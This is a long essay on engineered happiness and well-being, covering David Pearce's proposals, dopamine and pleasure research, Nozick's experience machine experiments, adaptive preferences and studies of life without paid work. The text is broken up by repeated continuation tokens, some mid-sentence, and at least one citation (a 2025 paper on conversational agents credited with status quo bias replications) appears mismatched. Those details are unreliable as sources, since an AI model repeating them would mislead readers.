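They also don't show which genes parents should choose. Pearce mentions a variant of the serotonin transporter gene, once called "the depression gene". Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested that gene and 17 other well-known candidates in samples of up to 443,000 people, and found that they predicted depression no better than genes picked at random. Mood seems to depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so parents can't yet select genes that would give a child a usual mood of +8.

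### Wanting and liking

As a first biological step, Pearce would enlarge the brain's dopamine system by adding cells and weakening the feedback that restrains them. He hopes for a hundredfold increase in people's capacity for well-being as a modest start. He notes in passing that dopamine is not a "pleasure molecule", but experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggest that this is a serious problem for the plan.

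Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies make similar faces. Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking, and measures wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine cells in some rats' reward circuits. These rats would have starved beside a full bowl, yet they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mutant mice with extra dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure in eating it. Opioid stimulation of small "hotspots" in the brain, one of them about a cubic millimetre, does increase the lip-licking.

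Other laboratories have repeatedly found that dopamine affects animals' effort more than their apparent enjoyment. The evidence in people is less consistent. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo, on separate days. Music gave them more pleasure on the first drug and less on the second.

The distinction between wanting and enjoying affects how to read Pearce's favourite experiment. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a current into their own brains. In later experiments rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some starved, choosing the current over food. Pearce calls such a rat a "little bundle of joy". But pressing a lever shows wanting, and a rat could want the current badly without enjoying it much. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this possibility in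 1991 with electrodes that made rats eat greedily. While the current was on, the rats showed no more liking for sugar than usual, and sometimes showed more disgust.

The few human cases are disturbing. In about 1970, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man a button that stimulated his brain. The man pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff took it away. Heath was trying to make a gay man heterosexual, so repeating the experiment would be unethical. In a case described in 1986, a woman with an electrode for chronic pain found that it also produced erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected herself and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Both patients reported some pleasure, but their behaviour looks more like addiction than happiness.

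More dopamine cells might therefore make people pursue rewards more without enjoying them more. Pearce also wants to strengthen the brain's opioid pathways, which fits Berridge's results better. But he is wrong to treat the electrode experiments as proof that bliss can last.

### A woman who feels little pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, who lives in Scotland, is better evidence that a person can do well with very little distress. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, but she rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10 and took only paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case. She had broken a wrist without needing painkillers, and chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire. She was talkative and optimistic,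 and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

Cameron has a common variant that weakens an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. She also lacks a stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than his mother. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made the same deletion in human cells and found that the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. This supports the genetic explanation, but Cameron remains the only evidence that having both the variant and the deletion leaves a person so free of anxiety.

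No drug has reproduced her condition. Researchers have developed many drugs that block FAAH, but by 2023 none had passed human trials and reached patients. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH.

Cameron's condition also has drawbacks. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Her hip had badly degenerated before she knew anything was wrong, and she has said that a warning would have been nice. She forgets words mid-sentence, which may or may not have the same cause. Her pain scale has lost its lower end more than it has moved up, so she no longer gets the information that pain would provide. Pearce wants to avoid this loss. He would start by choosing gene variants that make people tolerant of pain but still able to feel it, and would later let artificial devices detect danger for them.

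### Two people with the same ups and downs

Suppose Hannah and Owen lead identical lives. Their moods rise and fall by the same amounts, but Owen's is always ten points higher, on a scale where zero is neutral and anything below it feels bad.

| | Hannah | Owen | Owen, if mood stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening with an old friend | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Ordinary day | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Quarrel with a sister | −3 | 7 | 7 |
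| Son in hospital | −5 | 5 | 5 |

If moods guide people only by comparison, Owen loses nothing. Making up with his sister would take him from 7 back to 11 and Hannah from −3 back to 1. Each would gain 4 points, so each has the same reason to call.

The last column shows what happens if a brain can't register anything above 10. An evening with his friend now feels the same to Owen as any other day, so he has less reason to invite her. A higher set-point therefore needs a higher maximum. Pearce recognises this and expects that people will eventually have to rewrite genes to raise the maximum, because choosing among existing variants won't be enough.

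People may also act only when their mood falls below some threshold. If Hannah phones her sister only when she feels bad, Owen, who never feels bad, will never phone his by the same rule. His threshold would have to rise with his mood, and nobody knows whether it would. Pearce's hyperthymic people seem to function well, but psychiatrists use that word only for very happy people who aren't manic, so it excludes many people whose happiness has wrecked their judgement.

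One difference would remain even on a perfect scale, because people sometimes compare an experience with having no experience at all. If dental surgery would make each of them feel 6 points worse, Hannah would be at −5 during it and Owen at 5. Going by feeling alone, she would ask for a general anaesthetic and he would rather stay awake. But Owen has more reason to fasten his seat belt, because he would lose more by dying. Pearce argues likewise that humanity would guard against catastrophe more carefully if everyone loved life.

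### Grief and protest

Suppose Owen's father dies and Owen falls 10 points, to 1. For weeks he thinks of little else and would give almost anything to have his father back, yet he never feels bad. The same loss would put Hannah at −9. Huxley evidently thought that people have good reason to grieve, and Pearce admits that a friend who wouldn't let your death spoil his whole day might not seem much of a friend.

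Pearce could reply that Owen's love shows in what he remembers and does. That is a good answer for a modest shift in mood, since cheerful people already grieve less painfully than gloomy ones and nobody thinks they loved their fathers less. It is less convincing for a world where nobody ever feels worse than neutral. A man who had injured a child by careless driving would feel worse than usual and still feel fine. Pearce would keep a "functional analogue" of guilt that made the man apologise and drive more slowly, but the child's parents might reasonably think that he had not understood what he did.

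In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick objects on political grounds that unhappy people have often led social change, and that people whom a drug keeps happy would stop challenging their place. Pearce, by contrast, says that low mood makes people submit, and that a tyrant would do better with drugs that depress people than with drugs that excite them. He points to monkeys that rose in rank on antidepressants. In one experiment, Michael Raleigh and colleagues (1991) removed the top male from twelve groups of vervet monkeys and treated one of the remaining males in each. Those given drugs that boosted serotonin always became dominant. But every group still had a top male, so the drugs helped individual monkeys rise within a hierarchy, while reformers usually want to change the hierarchy itself. Pearce himself says that his argument isn't decisive and that good human studies are lacking.

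Severe depression keeps people from campaigning, so relieving it would probably help reform. For people who are already well, how much events change their happiness matters more than how happy they usually are. If an unfair boss lowers Owen's happiness by 4 points, he has as much reason to complain as Hannah does. A government that designed the treatment could dull only people's response to unfairness and leave them as fond of their friends as before.

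Pearce's own plans would give somebody that opportunity. He expects societies to need "neuro-architectural planning permission" as people redesign their minds, and tighter control of reproduction once nobody ages. He also suggests genetic checks on candidates for political office, so that voters can avoid people with dangerous tendencies. He means these as safeguards, but whoever ran them would have much of Mustapha Mond's power.

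### Whether anyone could go back

Parents who edited an embryo's genes would be choosing for someone who cannot yet agree, and for that person's descendants. Pearce replies that ordinary reproduction is an experiment too, since parents already gamble with their children's genes. The comparison is fair for a single family. But genetic problems that arise by chance vary from child to child, and if millions of parents chose the same popular edit and it proved harmful, it could harm all their children in the same way.

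A happier population might also never want to change back. Pearce imagines a civilisation without ageing, disease or suffering, whose people would think it insane to bring suffering back. He counts this in favour of his plan, but their approval might be no better evidence than Lenina's gladness that she wasn't a Gamma. The same doubt applies to people today who say that suffering gives life depth, since they have never lived without it.

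People who have known both conditions would be better judges. Someone can experience both by taking a drug for a year, stopping, and then deciding whether to start again. Pearce values drugs partly because their effects are easy to reverse, but he would still prefer children to be born happy, and those children would have no other condition to compare with their own.

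## Whether happiness is enough for a good life

Someone with the raised mood that Pearce proposes would still have real friends and work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would give those up for pleasant experiences alone. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain through electrodes while you float in a tank, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He also thought they want to be a certain sort of person, which he believed was impossible for someone floating in a tank.

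His argument against hedonism has five steps.

1. If hedonism is true, only the way a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, most people would be better off in the machine.
4. Most reasonable people, thinking only of their own good, would rather stay out.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

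If all this is right, hedonism is probably false. The argument can't prove it false, because the last step infers what is valuable from what people value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of wealth. Even if most people value wealth, someone who doesn't isn't necessarily mistaken.

Many philosophers nevertheless treated the argument as decisive. In the *Survey Results* of PhilPapers' 2020 survey of philosophers, 13 per cent of 1,642 respondents would enter the machine and 77 per cent would not. The experiments of the past fifteen years mostly test steps 4 and 5.

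### What people choose when the question changes

The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). But about a third of that group ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to set these aside.

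Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his scenario, a stranger comes to your door and explains that your brain was connected to a machine by mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you want to be disconnected. If people value reality as Nozick thought, most should say yes. De Brigard gave three versions to groups of 24 students, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. When he told students nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. The figure was 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

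De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The bias is well established in other settings. According to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four classic tests of it and found strong support in three. But De Brigard's results are weaker evidence of the bias than they look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 per cent as evidence of it without mentioning the prison, which gave people a good reason to stay in the machine. The 54 per cent is a fairer comparison with Weijers's 84 per cent, but it comes from only 24 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters.

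The students also stood to lose everyone they knew, an objection the philosopher Basil Smith raised in 2011. When he stressed to a more varied group that they would have to start their lives afresh, 71 per cent stayed connected. Someone who has just learned that his family is simulated may still love them, and his reluctance to lose them is not simply a bias.

Weijers tried to write a scenario with no status quo. His students read about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked which would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society and assuming that the machine never fails. Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent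 for Nozick's original scenario.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) divides this gap of about 40 points into three parts. Removing distractions such as the fear of breakdown accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and removing the status quo for 12. By this breakdown, status quo bias explains about 30% of the gap. That may be an overestimate, because readers of the passage that divides Boris's life in two also learn how much he enjoyed the machine.

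Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that both the majority preference for reality and Nozick's explanation of it disappear once the flaws in the question are fixed. They have shown that Nozick's argument is far from conclusive, but their results don't support hedonism either. The machine offered Boris a vastly more enjoyable life, so a hedonist should expect nearly everyone to recommend it, but 45 per cent didn't.

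Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people recruited online whether a character named Boris should choose real life or an equally pleasant life in the machine. Seventy-three said he should choose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more fun. Rowland suggests that many people think reality matters but that pleasure matters more. This also fits De Brigard's results, in which far more people chose to leave the machine for a real life in Monaco than for one in prison.

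Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, identifies a further difficulty, which he calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 95 per cent sure hedonism is true should still choose reality, because they lose nothing by doing so and reality might have some value. The experiment therefore shows that few people are certain reality is worthless, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

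In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. Only 29 per cent of their participants would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take the pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, so some people probably refuse the machine because they don't want to leave that world. Hindriks and Douven also tried a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, but that can't test hedonism, because someone who functions better gains more than pleasure.

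Other people are a large part of what makes reality attractive. In an online test, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that contained no real people, only improved versions of those they liked, and 42 per cent said yes. The share was 68 per cent among another 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already accepted places of their own. If people behaved as they answered, each person who entered would give those around them less reason to stay out, and a whole society could move into machines without anyone being forced.

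In the first of these tests, people who had felt depressed during the past week were also more willing to enter. Weijers warns that this pattern could be due to chance, because he checked many traits without correcting for that. If the pattern is real, some people want the machine because their present lives are bad, and a better life outside might change their minds.

In the main experiment since 2020, K. Inglis (2021) described a world in which every creature that can feel is connected to a machine giving constant heroin-like pleasure, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future to aim for. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. This isn't a clean test of hedonism, because participants may have been judging whether such a world was morally good, or imagining that it would be dull. But it does suggest that Western students aren't the only people who dislike the idea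 of such a future. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that Nozick's case fails, and adds risk aversion to the explanation.

Expertise does not seem to help. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers answered different versions of the story only slightly more consistently than other people did, and that they ignored or embellished the description at least as often.

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked people more directly how well a man's life had gone for him. They described a painter named Richard and varied his happiness, his wish to paint and his success, one at a time. All three affected people's judgements, and happiness had an especially strong effect. The study probably understates what an objective-list theorist cares about, since it used professional success and fame instead of love or knowledge. Even so, its results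 support the same conclusion as Rowland's reading of the machine. Most people seem to think that happiness is a large part of a good life but not all of it.

### Sour grapes and Mond's question

These answers come from people who grew up in the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia's article suggests that most people may come to choose the machine as virtual reality becomes familiar. Whether that choice would show that the machine was good for them depends partly on how they came to prefer it.

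The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference is adaptive because it changes without his noticing, to relieve the strain of wanting what he can't have. Elster contrasts him with someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Buddhist might, and with someone who has tried both options and learned which she likes. One way to distinguish the fox from someone who has tasted grapes and disliked them is to bring the grapes within reach, since he will probably want them again and she will not.

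The economist Amartya Sen saw that this could mislead governments. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after a terrible famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. A government that relied on these complaints to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

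The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were badly nourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not think of themselves as deprived or demand better until a government programme taught them about their situation. Nussbaum concludes that a government should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health, friendship and play, whether or not people ask for them, but should let adults decide whether to use them. For example, someone who chooses to fast still has the capability to be well nourished, which a starving person lacks.

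Outsiders can apply this idea too freely. The philosopher Serene Khader warned in 2011 that what looks like an adaptive preference may be a shrewd trade-off. A woman who stays in a bad marriage because she would lose her children if she left may be fully aware of what she is giving up.

When Mond asked what contented citizens had been degraded from, he assumed any answer would need an outside standard. Sen's widows are a counterexample. They presumably wanted to be healthy, so a doctor who told them they were ill was applying a standard they shared. Lenina's life can also be criticised by her own standards, because she would like to keep seeing one man and the customs she approves of get in her way.

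This kind of criticism doesn't apply to the Epsilon lift operator, because Huxley mentions no thwarted wishes of his. But Mond's question can still be answered in his case. The technicians degraded him from the position he would have had if they had given the same embryo enough oxygen. Parents make this comparison when a difficult birth leaves a child with brain damage, and few would think the child's cheerfulness made up for the injury.

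Mond could reply that preferring the undamaged life relies on a standard the Epsilon doesn't hold. That is true, but two of the things Mond himself praises, hard work and consumption, are useful mainly to the State, and the Epsilon chose neither. If every judgement of the Epsilon's life relies on somebody else's standard, the objection applies to Mond as much as to his critics.

An objective-list theorist still has to explain how Shakespeare could be good for the Epsilon, who would never enjoy the plays. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), held that a person's good must be something he would find at least partly attractive "if he were rational and aware". Applying this to the Epsilon means imagining him with the damage repaired. The repaired man may be too different from the Epsilon for his tastes to determine what is good for the Epsilon now.

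### Approval before and after

Asking people whether their own lives are good is one way to avoid a dispute about standards, but a person may answer differently before and after their mind is altered.

Someone who is asked before a change judges it by values she has lived by, and she can still refuse it, but she doesn't know what the new condition is like. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld devices for a week. The two groups were about equally happy, but the healthy people had imagined that life on dialysis would be much worse. People may therefore refuse a change that would suit them, both because they forecast badly and because they are used to things as they are. Bad forecasts may also lead them to accept a harmful change.

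Someone who is asked after a treatment whether it was good for her knows what the new condition is like, but the treatment may have caused her approval. Suppose a pill makes people satisfied with whatever has just happened to them. Everyone who takes it will be glad they took it, and they would be just as glad if they had been forced to take it. Their gladness is no evidence that the pill was good for them, because they would be glad even if it was bad for them.

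People can also be content with their lives without consenting, even in retrospect, to what was done to them. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned a young man, Dax Cowart, so badly that he begged his doctors to stop treating him. They refused, and he survived, blind and disfigured. He became a lawyer and said he was happy, but he insisted for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to override him. Likewise, a government that pointed to its contented citizens would show at most that they liked the result.

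Nozick's two versions of the experience machine differ in whether users can reconsider their choice. In the 1974 version, they come out every two years to choose what to experience next, so they can compare the two lives and change their minds. In *The Examined Life* (1989), they enter for good and forget that they did. Because they don't know they are in the machine, they can never approve of it afterwards, and their only decision about it comes before they can know what they are choosing.

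Asking people whether they approve of a treatment both before and after they have it is better than asking only once, but it isn't always enough. A volunteer for the satisfaction pill approves both times, yet her second answer adds nothing to the first unless someone confirms that she can still disapprove of other things. If she still complains about her noisy neighbours and an unfair boss, her gladness that she had the treatment is some evidence in the treatment's favour, but it is very little evidence if she no longer complains about anything.

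### Four lives compared

The table shows how good each kind of theorist would probably judge the lives of four people to be for those people themselves. The first is an ordinary soma user in the World State, and the second is a well-informed adult who permanently enters Nozick's machine. The third is Owen, from the earlier example, who has a raised mood and keeps his friends and projects. The fourth is a woman in an abundant society who looks after her frail father because he wants her to do it, though a machine could.

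| | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soma user | Fairly good | Good by present desires, doubtful by informed ones | Poor |
| Willing machine user | Very good | Disputed | Poor, apart from the pleasure |
| Owen | Very good | Good | Good, with a doubt about grief |
| Carer | Depends on her mood | Good, if she wants to do it | Good, if she has time for other things |

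A hedonist need not admire the soma user's life, since the user could be much happier on the kind of drug Pearce wants. A desire theorist's answer depends on which desires count. The soma user mostly wants what she has, but it is much less certain that she would still want it if she knew what the State had done to her and had tried living with a family.

Someone who enters the experience machine fulfils her wish to enter, and if she only ever wanted pleasant experiences, a desire theorist has no objection. But most people would want more than that once inside. A woman who believes she is raising a daughter, for example, wants her daughter to be happy, and that desire is unfulfilled because the daughter doesn't exist. Whether this makes her life worse depends on whether desires count when they rest on a false belief that she chose to have.

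Her life would also have some value on an objective list theory. If she worked out a proof herself while in the machine, she would understand some real mathematics. She might also have real friends if the machine connected her to other users, but Weijers's version has only one person per machine, which rules that out.

All three theorists can approve of Owen's life, which makes it the best case for engineered happiness. An objective-list theorist who counts fitting emotions as good might still rate it lower because his father's death never makes him feel bad.

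They disagree most about the carer. If she is often tired and sad, a hedonist has to say that the machine user's life is better for the person living it. An objective-list theorist would point to her love for her father and the difficult work she does well, but should also count rest, friends and learning, so a carer with no time for these would not do well on the list. Many carers today have no alternative, but with abundance this woman could hand her father's care to the machine for a week, so her staying is better evidence that she wants to be there.

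The hedonist's best reply starts from a fact missing from the table, that the carer's work helps her father while the machine user's imaginary triumphs help nobody. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people who compare a real life with a simulated one are partly judging what each life contributes to the world. A hedonist can agree that the carer's life is more admirable and more useful but deny that it is better for her.

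That reply doesn't cover Marta, whose paid friend pretends to like her, because her false belief neither harms anyone else nor prevents any good. The hedonist can rely on a principle that Bramble defends in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects how her experiences feel. In ordinary life a false friend usually causes pain in the end, so people learn to hate being deceived, and they still hate it in an invented case where the pain never comes.

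Many people accept Bramble's principle when it is stated generally, but Weijers notes that they tend to contradict it when he asks about someone who is insulted behind her back and never finds out. Surveys can't show which answer they should give up. But it would be hard to persuade Marta beforehand that nothing she cared about was at stake.

People can choose sensibly between futures without knowing whether happiness is enough for a good life. Buscicchi's freebie problem undermines Rowland's experiment, but the same reasoning is good advice when two futures would be equally happy. Unless people are certain that hedonism is true, they should choose the future with real friends. The choice is harder when the machine offers much more pleasure. A society that could raise people's moods as Owen's was raised would narrow that difference without putting anyone in a machine.

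## Whether people live well without paid work

Many millions of people live without paid work, including people who have lost a job, retirees, and those who live on a windfall or a spouse's wages. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on these groups to help predict how everyone else might fare if AI took over most jobs. They conclude that people can live well without paid employment, but that many who lose it against their will do not. In an American poll they cite, however, 67 per cent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

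All four authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops AI and would gain if people worried less about losing their jobs. They say the views are their own, and they report plenty of harm. But they acknowledge that they chose studies by judgement, so another team might have chosen different ones. They leave out trials of basic income and an experiment in refugee camps that bears directly on their question.

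### Why mood and life satisfaction can move apart

Suppose Karl's mood is 5 out of 10 during an hour at work and 7 during an hour of free time. On a day with eight waking hours of each, his mood averages 6. He then loses his job and has sixteen free hours a day, but he is worried, so his mood during them is only 6, the same average as before. But when an interviewer asks how satisfied he is with his life, he thinks about where he expected to be at forty-five and answers 5, down from 7 when he had a job.

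Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed people in Germany were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but felt about as good over an average day because they spent more of it on leisure. A hedonist who looked only at daily mood would conclude that unemployment did them no harm.

Retirement can affect purpose and health differently from enjoyment. On average, retired people have a slightly weaker sense of purpose than people still at work, but those who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom often gain purpose. Retired people can also enjoy their days while their memory slowly gets worse. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared countries with different retirement policies and concluded that early retirement reduces cognitive ability. Later studies in the United States and Britain supported this conclusion.

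### What people lose with a job

The best-known study of unemployment took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel took a team there late in 1931, when most families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging. A researcher watching the main street saw only 6 of 68 men walk its length without stopping, compared with 12 of 32 women, who still had households to run. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who longed to return to the factory, and not only for the money, because stuck at home "one isn't really alive".

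Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get five latent benefits from them. A job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them status and an identity, keeps them regularly active, and involves them in a purpose larger than their own. She thought unemployed people became distressed mainly because they lost these benefits.

The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that unemployment harms people mainly through lack of money, because people who can't pay their bills can't plan their lives. The figures from Marienthal partly support him. Jahoda's team sorted families by their outlook. Those they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while those they called apathetic had about 19. Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre (2001) compared the two theories among unemployed Australians. Financial strain predicted well-being best,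 but status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it. They questioned people only once, so part of the link with financial strain may arise because distress makes people feel poorer.

Evidence from Denmark, which has generous benefits, suggests that an abundant society could not solve the problems of joblessness just by paying everyone. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012) studied workers whose plants had closed, since a closure puts healthy and sick workers out of work alike. These workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the absolute increase is small. If 2 in every 1,000 would have died anyway, a 79 per cent rise makes it between 3 and 4.

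Money still makes a large difference. Carlos Riumallo-Herl and colleagues (2014) found that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Workers with savings coped better in the United States, but wealth made no difference in Europe. Americans and Europeans also differ in their attitudes to work, so differences in benefits may not explain the whole gap.

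Researchers disagree about how long losing a job lowers people's satisfaction with life. Several studies found that people stayed less satisfied even after they got another job. Tamkinat Rauf (2021) challenged this with newer methods and American data, but Andreas Eberl and colleagues (2023) used the same methods in Germany and found effects that lasted at least five years.

### When the unemployed reach retirement

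Retirement may change little about an unemployed person's daily life or income. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used this similarity to separate the effect of status from the effect of money. The study followed people into retirement using a German survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 1984 and 2009. People who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied with their lives as before, but people who retired from unemployment became more satisfied. Their gain was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or roughly twice what newlyweds gain, according to a press summary in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). This returned them to their level of satisfaction before their last spell of unemployment (VoxEU, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*).

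They attribute this to the social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which makes people without one feel that they are failing. The norm doesn't apply to pensioners. Retirement also ends the search for work, with its applications and rejections, so part of the gain may be relief at no longer having to hope. In a society with no jobs to look for, people would escape both pressures.

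The review treats choice as one of the main reasons retirees do better than the unemployed. But Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain from retiring was even larger for people who retired because of outside events rather than by choice. These people hadn't chosen to lose their jobs either. A change in what others expect of people can therefore help them even when they had no say in it, so choice can't be the whole explanation.

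### Retirement, chosen and forced

Retired people are the largest group who live without working, and most do well. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent are satisfied with their lives. Mo Wang (2007) followed Americans through retirement and found that the well-being of about 70 per cent hardly changed. About a quarter felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5 per cent, often people leaving unpleasant jobs, steadily improved. He found no group whose well-being fell permanently, although he could only include people who lived for about eight years after retiring. These findings are evidence against Mustapha Mond's claim in *Brave New World* that workers could not stand a four-hour day.

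Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had to stop working, usually because of ill health, redundancy or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to stop, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. Part of the gap may come from how people remember events, since someone unhappy in retirement has more reason to say they were forced into it.

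Many retirees find other sources of what their jobs gave them. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and to have a stronger sense of purpose. These benefits appear with as little as one hour of volunteering a week and grow little beyond two hours. Much of this evidence compares people who chose to volunteer with people who didn't, and healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer. If even part of the effect is real, people need far less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

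Caring for others is a less reliable substitute for paid work. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who bring up their grandchildren are often under strain, grandfathers more than grandmothers. Some writers hope that people will turn to care once machines do other work, but whether this would be good for them may depend on how many hours each person does and whether they can stop.

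Generalising from retirees can make life without paid work look easier than it would be for younger people. Most retirees have a career behind them, and their neighbours think they have earned a rest. A woman of twenty-five whose profession has disappeared has no such career behind her, and she might have to fill sixty years rather than twenty.

### A job or the same money

Hussam and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of having a job from the effects of being paid. They studied Rohingya refugees in camps in southern Bangladesh, where about 780,000 Rohingya had fled from ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. The refugees cannot legally hold jobs, and 78 per cent of those in the study qualified as depressed. The researchers assigned 745 adults, by camp block, to one of three arrangements for eight weeks.

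- A control group received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering short surveys.
- A cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same surveys.
- A work group also received about 450 taka a week, but earned it by working three days. Four times a day they walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.

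The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. The job raised the index by 0.21 units. The cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost someone close in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not. Unlike the other measures, life satisfaction rose in both groups.

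After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week. More than half were willing to do it unpaid, even when they could have had 200 taka for answering a brief survey instead. The paper's abstract gives 66 per cent, but its detailed figures come to about 55. Workers who received a certificate to show to employers felt no better than those who didn't, which suggests that the job's benefits didn't come from hopes of finding another.

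Hussam and colleagues also looked for the reasons. Their results overlap only partly with what Creed and Macintyre found in Australia.

| What a job may give | Unemployed Australians | Rohingya workers |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Predicted well-being | A calendar of workdays made no difference |
| Social contact | No separate link | Little sign of an effect |
| Status and identity | Predicted well-being | Workers, mainly men, felt more valuable to their families |
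| Regular activity | No separate link | Well-being fell with each day since the last shift |
| Shared purpose | Predicted well-being | Little sign of an effect |

Status is the only benefit that mattered in both places. Men in the work group rated themselves as more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash seem to have felt slightly less valuable than before, although both groups brought home the same amount. Hussam and colleagues couldn't vary most of these benefits separately, so the table suggests possible causes but doesn't prove them.

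The experiment is good evidence that cash is a poor substitute for a job where people are poor, out of work against their will and used to judging a man by what he earns. But it lasted only two months, and the job was easy and part-time. The effect could also be weaker in an abundant society. In the camps, 450 taka could at least double what a refugee consumed in a week, so a worker's family had good reason to be grateful. A family that already has everything it needs might be less grateful for a wage, particularly if the government created the job to keep the worker busy.

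### Lottery winners and a thousand dollars a month

Lottery winners show what happens when people suddenly have more money but can keep their jobs. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Chance decided how much each player won, so the researchers could compare similar people who won larger prizes, smaller prizes or nothing. Each 100,000 dollars after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale. This lasting gain counts against Pearce's doubts about wealth, and most of it seems to have come from feeling financially secure. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effects on happiness and mental health from zero.

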